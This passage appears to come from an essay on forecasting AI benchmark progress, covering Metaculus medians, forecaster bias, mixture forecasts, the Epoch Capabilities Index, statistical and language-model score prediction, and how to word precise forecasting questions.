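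### The median date for weakly general AI

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though scores on most tests rose. In late October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027. The date could move later for several reasons even if no one thought AI had become less capable.

The simplest reason a forecast's median date changes is that time passes. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 thinks there is an even chance of success within two years, and that the chance per month is constant. The median date is January 2027. If a year passes without success and the forecaster's estimate of the monthly chance stays the same, the median becomes January 2028.

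This effect could still have moved the October forecast. The crowd had put 25% of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026. If everyone had ruled those dates out and rescaled the remaining probability, the new median would have been the old 62.5th percentile, which is later than September 2027.

Another explanation is that scores rose on tests outside the question's criteria. Progress on FrontierMath doesn't help a model explore 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and few companies have a reason to test their models on those criteria. The Metaculus question about MMLU alone supports this, since it was still open nearly two years after Google announced a score of 90.0%. Forecasters on that question seem to have been predicting when it would resolve more than when a model would be good enough.

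It is less likely that forecasters in general lost confidence in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rating rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But these were different people from the Metaculus crowd, and someone could believe that AI will matter a great deal by 2040 and still expect a later date for four particular tests.

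The mix of forecasters may also have changed. If newcomers read "unified" more strictly than earlier forecasters, the median forecast would move later even if nobody had changed their mind. The median alone can't show whether this happened, so someone would need to compare the forecasts of people who answered in both years.

After Minerva's result in mid-2022, the Metaculus forecast for when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven. That shift was too small, since AI systems reached the gold standard three years after Minerva. Forecasters could see that a new mathematics record was relevant because the question was clear, with a single criterion and a public olympiad result each year.

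### Are forecasters too cautious?

In many of these misses, the crowds underestimated progress. They did so on MATH and MMLU in 2022, MMLU again in 2023, all four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament, and Cybench and OSWorld in 2025. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from an earlier tournament and also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

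But the forecasters had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and their forecasts showed no overall bias across the 69 questions. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. That suggests overconfidence, which shifting every forecast upwards would not fix.

The persuasion tournament also contains evidence that forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

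Several benchmark forecasts were also too high, including the Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH in 2023 and all the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast a week later. For MATH at the end of 2024, the final median in Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) was 95.05% and the result was 94.8%, but the question closed on the day it resolved, so late forecasters had little left to predict.

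In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it by then, though the difference was small enough to be chance. If caution were the main problem, the people who expected faster progress should have done better.

The timing of large jumps in scores explains some forecasting errors that caution doesn't. Forecasts for FrontierMath were too low before o3 and too high after it. Forecasts for MATH were far too low before Minerva, and the Metaculus crowd's next forecast was too high. Forecasters seem to underestimate the chance of a jump before it happens, then expect too much progress in the months after it. MMLU doesn't fit this pattern, because Hypermind's crowd underestimated progress on it in both 2022 and 2023.

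The contests also provide fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. One model, Minerva, affected Hypermind's MATH result, the Samotsvety forecast and the first stage of the persuasion tournament. A few unexpected models can therefore make many forecasters look too cautious at once.

Raising all the 2025 forecasts equally to correct for caution would have made them only slightly more accurate. On the four AI Digest benchmarks with percentage scores, outcomes averaged 6.6 points above the median forecasts. Adding 6.6 points to each median, a figure nobody could have known in advance, would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The total error would have fallen from 40.4 points to 39.0.

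## Methods that rely less on one record score

Other methods address the inputs to a forecast instead of correcting the result. A forecaster can consider several possible starting scores and rates of progress, use results from many tests and models, or predict a score from a test's description. Question writers can also remove some of the uncertainty before anyone makes a forecast.

### Mixture forecasts

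A mixture forecast is a weighted combination of simpler forecasts. The forecaster assigns a probability to each plausible starting score and each plausible rate of progress, calculates a forecast for every pair, and adds the forecasts together, weighting each by the probability of its pair.

Suppose the best score on a test is either 55% or 72%, depending on whether a newly announced result counts, and the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it does. About a tenth of the tasks are faulty, so the ceiling is near 90%. The forecaster uses log-odds with that ceiling and gives equal probability to gains of 1 and 2 over the next 12 months. (MATH gained at a rate of about 2 a year in its first 16 months, on the ordinary log-odds scale.) For the lower start and the slower rate, the calculation is:

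1. Convert the starting score: ln(55 / (90 − 55)) = 0.45.
2. Add the year's gain: 0.45 + 1 = 1.45.
3. Convert back: 90 / (1 + e^(−1.45)) = 73%.
4. Multiply the probabilities: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| Starting score | Gain in log-odds | Probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.2 | 73% |
| 55% | 2 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 72% | 1 | 0.3 | 82% |
| 72% | 2 | 0.3 | 87% |

Each of these forecasts also has its own error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the mixture has a median of 83% and an 80% interval from 72% to 88%. A single forecast that assumed a start of 72% and a gain of 1.5, with the same error, would have a median of 85% and an 80% interval from 81% to 87%. The mixture's interval is about two and a half times as wide, and almost all the extra width is at the lower end because the ceiling leaves little room at the top.

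Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the wider forecast scores 0.7 lower if the outcome is 85%, but 2.1 higher if it is 75%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the starting score and the rate are independent. They usually aren't, because the forecaster estimates the rate from a record that ends with today's score. If the faster rate has a 70% chance with the higher starting score and a 30% chance with the lower one, the bottom of the interval drops from 72% to 70%.

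There is little evidence that mixtures work. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH was partly a mixture, since he reserved 12% for a year without significant progress, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The survey median for FrontierMath in 2025 was very close to the result, and it was accidentally a mixture because it combined forecasts from before and after o3. The example above resembles SWE-bench Verified in 2025, which ended at 80.9%, inside the mixture's interval and just outside the single guess's, but the example doesn't test the method because it was built after the result was known.

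The main weakness of a mixture is that its weights are a matter of judgement. When the doubt is about which result counts, the forecaster should try to settle it by reading the rules or asking the organisers before assigning probabilities. A mixture can also be hard to summarise. If the question in the example closed in a month, the outcome would probably be near 57% or near 74%, with little chance of anything in between. A single median would hide this, so the forecaster should give probabilities for bands of scores.

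### Capability indices

Results on other tests can help to fill gaps in one test's record. The Epoch Capabilities Index can do this because it treats the log-odds of a score as *a* × (*C* − *D*), where *C* is the system's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty. A system should score 50% when the two are equal. The slope *a* depends on how varied the tasks are. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with similarly hard questions separates systems sharply over a narrow range, while a test with a mix of easy and hard questions covers a wider range less precisely.

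Suppose system P scores 80% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, and system Q has taken only the hard test, scoring 73%. If both tests have a slope of 1, P's log-odds are 1.39 on the easy test and 0 on the hard one, so the hard test is 1.39 units harder. Q's log-odds on the hard test are 0.99, so on the easy test they should be 0.99 + 1.39 = 2.38, a score of about 92%.

The version Epoch AI published in December 2025 used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch's software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. It leaves out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because they have too little overlap with the rest.

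The formula determines only differences in capability, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's table of models up to August 2026 lists Claude Fable 5 as the latest record holder, at 162.5 (90% interval: 159.3 to 165.8). An index therefore also has an uncertain starting score. The interval extends about three points in either direction, which is two to three months of progress at the current trend of 14 points a year.

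To forecast the score on a particular test, a forecaster has to convert the index back into that test's score. Epoch AI lists FrontierMath scores of 9% for o1, which is at 140.65 on the index, and 27% for GPT-5, which is at 149.63. The log-odds of the score therefore rose by 1.32 while the index rose by 9.0 points, or about 0.147 per index point. If the index rose by 14 points a year, it would gain 5.6 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the end of that year, which would add 0.82 to the log-odds. This gives a year-end forecast of 46%, compared with an actual figure of 40.7%.

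That result is respectable, but it depends on the choice of models. The forecast is 56% with o3 (10% at 144.25) in place of o1, and 39% with o4-mini (17% at 143.53). Epoch reduces this dependence by fitting each curve to every model with a score.

Epoch AI tested the index by extending the trend as of September 2024, a date it chose as the worst case for the method. The line slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. Even a modest error on the index can matter for a single benchmark, though. Epoch estimates that progress accelerated in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. A forecast that assumed the old pace for a year would therefore be about 7 points too low on the index, and would predict a score of 26% on FrontierMath when the correct figure was 50%.

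Epoch also tested whether the index could predict METR's time horizons. It fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, within the range of 4 to 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated.

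An index could also show when the rate of progress has changed, but false alarms are common. In simulations by Epoch AI, its method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

Combining so many tests requires assuming that capability has a single dimension. Epoch AI found that the formula underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted several Claude models' scores on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A forecaster who expects Anthropic to set the next programming record should therefore predict a higher score than the index implies. When such differences are large, Epoch says that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

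Forecasts are also less reliable for new benchmarks, where most early scores are near zero and the curve is almost flat. Epoch thinks this makes its estimates of their difficulty too high, which would tend to make the forecasts too low. The objection to the index's units, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares to the units of IQ, matters less here because the forecaster converts the result back into a score.

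A single dimension does not help forecast unification, because it implies that the best system leads every test. If separate systems have between them passed every test, the chance that one system has passed them all is then close to 1 by assumption. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very good in its field.

### Compute, release dates and other benchmarks

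Another approach predicts benchmark scores from facts about the models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six versions of this approach. Two fit an S-curve that predicts the score directly from the computing power used in training or from the release date.

The other four methods work in two steps. A straight line first predicts a model's general ability from its computing power or release date, and an S-curve then predicts the benchmark score from that ability. The measure of ability is either the main factor behind scores on other benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The second step uses all the available models, so it depends much less on the latest record.

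Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then repeated this with the older groups combined. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the leading models, in percentage points. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses.

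| Intermediate measure | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main factor in other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date worked best when they also used the main factor from other benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues instead used Elo ratings for their actual forecasts, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating. They also avoided using computing power, because companies no longer disclose it for most leading models.

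They forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. The SWE-bench Verified and Cybench forecasts below are for systems with the best available harnesses. For RE-Bench they had only results from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best out of the models. The table compares their forecasts with the medians and outcomes from the AI Digest survey for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
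|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the statistical method missed in the same direction as the survey but did slightly better. On RE-Bench, it did much worse. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best system to match the expert reference score of 1 around December 2026, about a year later than it did. Their 95% interval included 2025, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

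They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of the models used to fit them predated the rise of reasoning models. The method's main weakness is that it uses release date as a stand-in for everything that improves over time, including computing power and training methods, so the forecast goes wrong when one of those starts to improve at a different pace. The back-tests provided little evidence about this weakness because some of their test periods lasted only two months.

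Scores also depend on the harness. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple harness, while the best public harness known to use that model reached 62.2%. They therefore made a separate forecast of 54% for simple harnesses in January 2026. The 80.9% outcome is not a test of that forecast, because that result was not limited to their harness.

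### Predicting a score from a description

A new benchmark has no scores to extrapolate. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could predict a score from a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and described the task, data and scoring method for each, leaving out the test's name and any results. They then asked several models, including GPT-5, to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

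| Method | Average error, 2023–2024 results | Average error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average score | 21.4 points | 23.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 points | 14.8 points |

GPT-5 cut the error by about a third. In a small comparison on 140 predictions, seven PhD students had an average error of 19.6 points, only slightly below the 21.7 points from always predicting the average.

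GPT-5 might have been reproducing some results from its training data. To check, Park and colleagues had it predict 79 results from papers that had just come out and were not yet indexed by search engines. With web search, its average error was 14.1 points overall and 9.3 points on its 23 most confident predictions. They excluded any prediction for which the search had found the paper itself.

GPT-5 was better at ranking. When two parts of the same benchmark differed in difficulty, it correctly predicted which would have the higher score well over half the time, and more often when the gap was large. This is more useful to someone deciding which test to build than to a forecaster who needs a number.

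An average error of 15 points equals six months of progress at 2.5 points a month. The predictions are also for two older models, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how far ahead the current best model is and then add a rate of progress. Such a prediction could reasonably be one of several starting scores in a mixture forecast.

The largest errors are a further reason for caution. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest and attributed 32 to underestimating how failures compound over several steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time. Another 13 errors involved tests whose designers had filtered the questions to make them hard, as designers of prominent new benchmarks often do.

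### Writing better questions

No forecasting method can settle what a badly worded question means. A good question specifies the harness, the version of the task set, the evaluator, the budget and a fallback source. If it covers several tests, it asks about each one separately and also asks whether a single system has passed them all.

Take this question: "Will an AI system score 80% on Terminal-Bench 4 and Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2027?" It doesn't give a version of Terminal-Bench or a source for either score, and two different models might pass the two tests. A better version has four parts, each with its own probability. At noon UTC on 31 December 2027:

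- (a) Will any model have a score of at least 80.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0?
- (b) Will any model have a score of at least 80.0% on Humanity's Last Exam?
- (c) Will the answers to (a) and (b) both be yes, whether or not the same model is responsible?
- (d) Will one model have both scores?

The following terms apply to every part:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Artificial Analysis for Terminal-Bench and the Center for AI Safety for Humanity's Last Exam. Developers' own figures do not count. |
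| Task set | The 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Later versions do not count. |
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center's standard set-up on the day the question opens. |
| Budget | No limit on cost, but the public must be able to buy the model and the setting used. |
| One model | The same named version on both tests. Reasoning effort may differ. A router or a group of different models does not count. |
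| Fallback | If an evaluator drops a test or changes its harness, its last archived results under the old rules decide. If no copy exists, the affected parts are void. |

A forecaster can now take a starting score from Artificial Analysis' results for Terminal-Bench 4.0 without mixing in figures from other evaluators. The leading score in those results is 67.2%.

Dividing the probability of (d) by that of (c) gives a conditional probability that forecasting sites seldom ask for. If the crowd puts (c) at 40% and (d) at 30%, this implies a 75% chance that one model has passed both tests, given that each has been passed by some model. Neither part is itself conditional, so no one has to refund bets.

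Forecasters still have to consider whether both evaluators will test a qualifying model, because a model that only one of them has tested can't satisfy (d), even if it could pass both tests. The fallback could also settle the question on old scores if an evaluator drops a test early in 2027. Naming a second evaluator would keep the scores current but would probably change the harness.

The usual objection to strict wording is that it makes a question precise but less relevant. Most people want to know whether AI can do a programmer's work, not how a model scores with mini-SWE-agent on 66 tasks, and a company might build an AI that can do so with a harness the question excludes. The objection has some merit because a question limited to the Standard harness would have excluded GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

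Loosening the wording of a forecasting question doesn't make the forecast more relevant. If half the forecasters assume that any harness counts and the other half assume a fixed one, their combined probability isn't a forecast for either question. It is better to keep the strict question that fixes the harness and add a second strict question that accepts any harness, provided a named evaluator has reproduced the score on hidden tasks. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much people expect better harnesses to add.

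A panel of judges may be the best option for the broader question about a programmer's work. The judges would have to use discretion, so the writer should name them in advance and publish examples of what they would accept.

Asking more questions spreads forecasters more thinly. Only ten people contributed to the Metaculus forecast for SWE-bench Verified that missed by 13 points. A site with few forecasters may do better to ask one strict question about the most important result than to ask four that few people answer.
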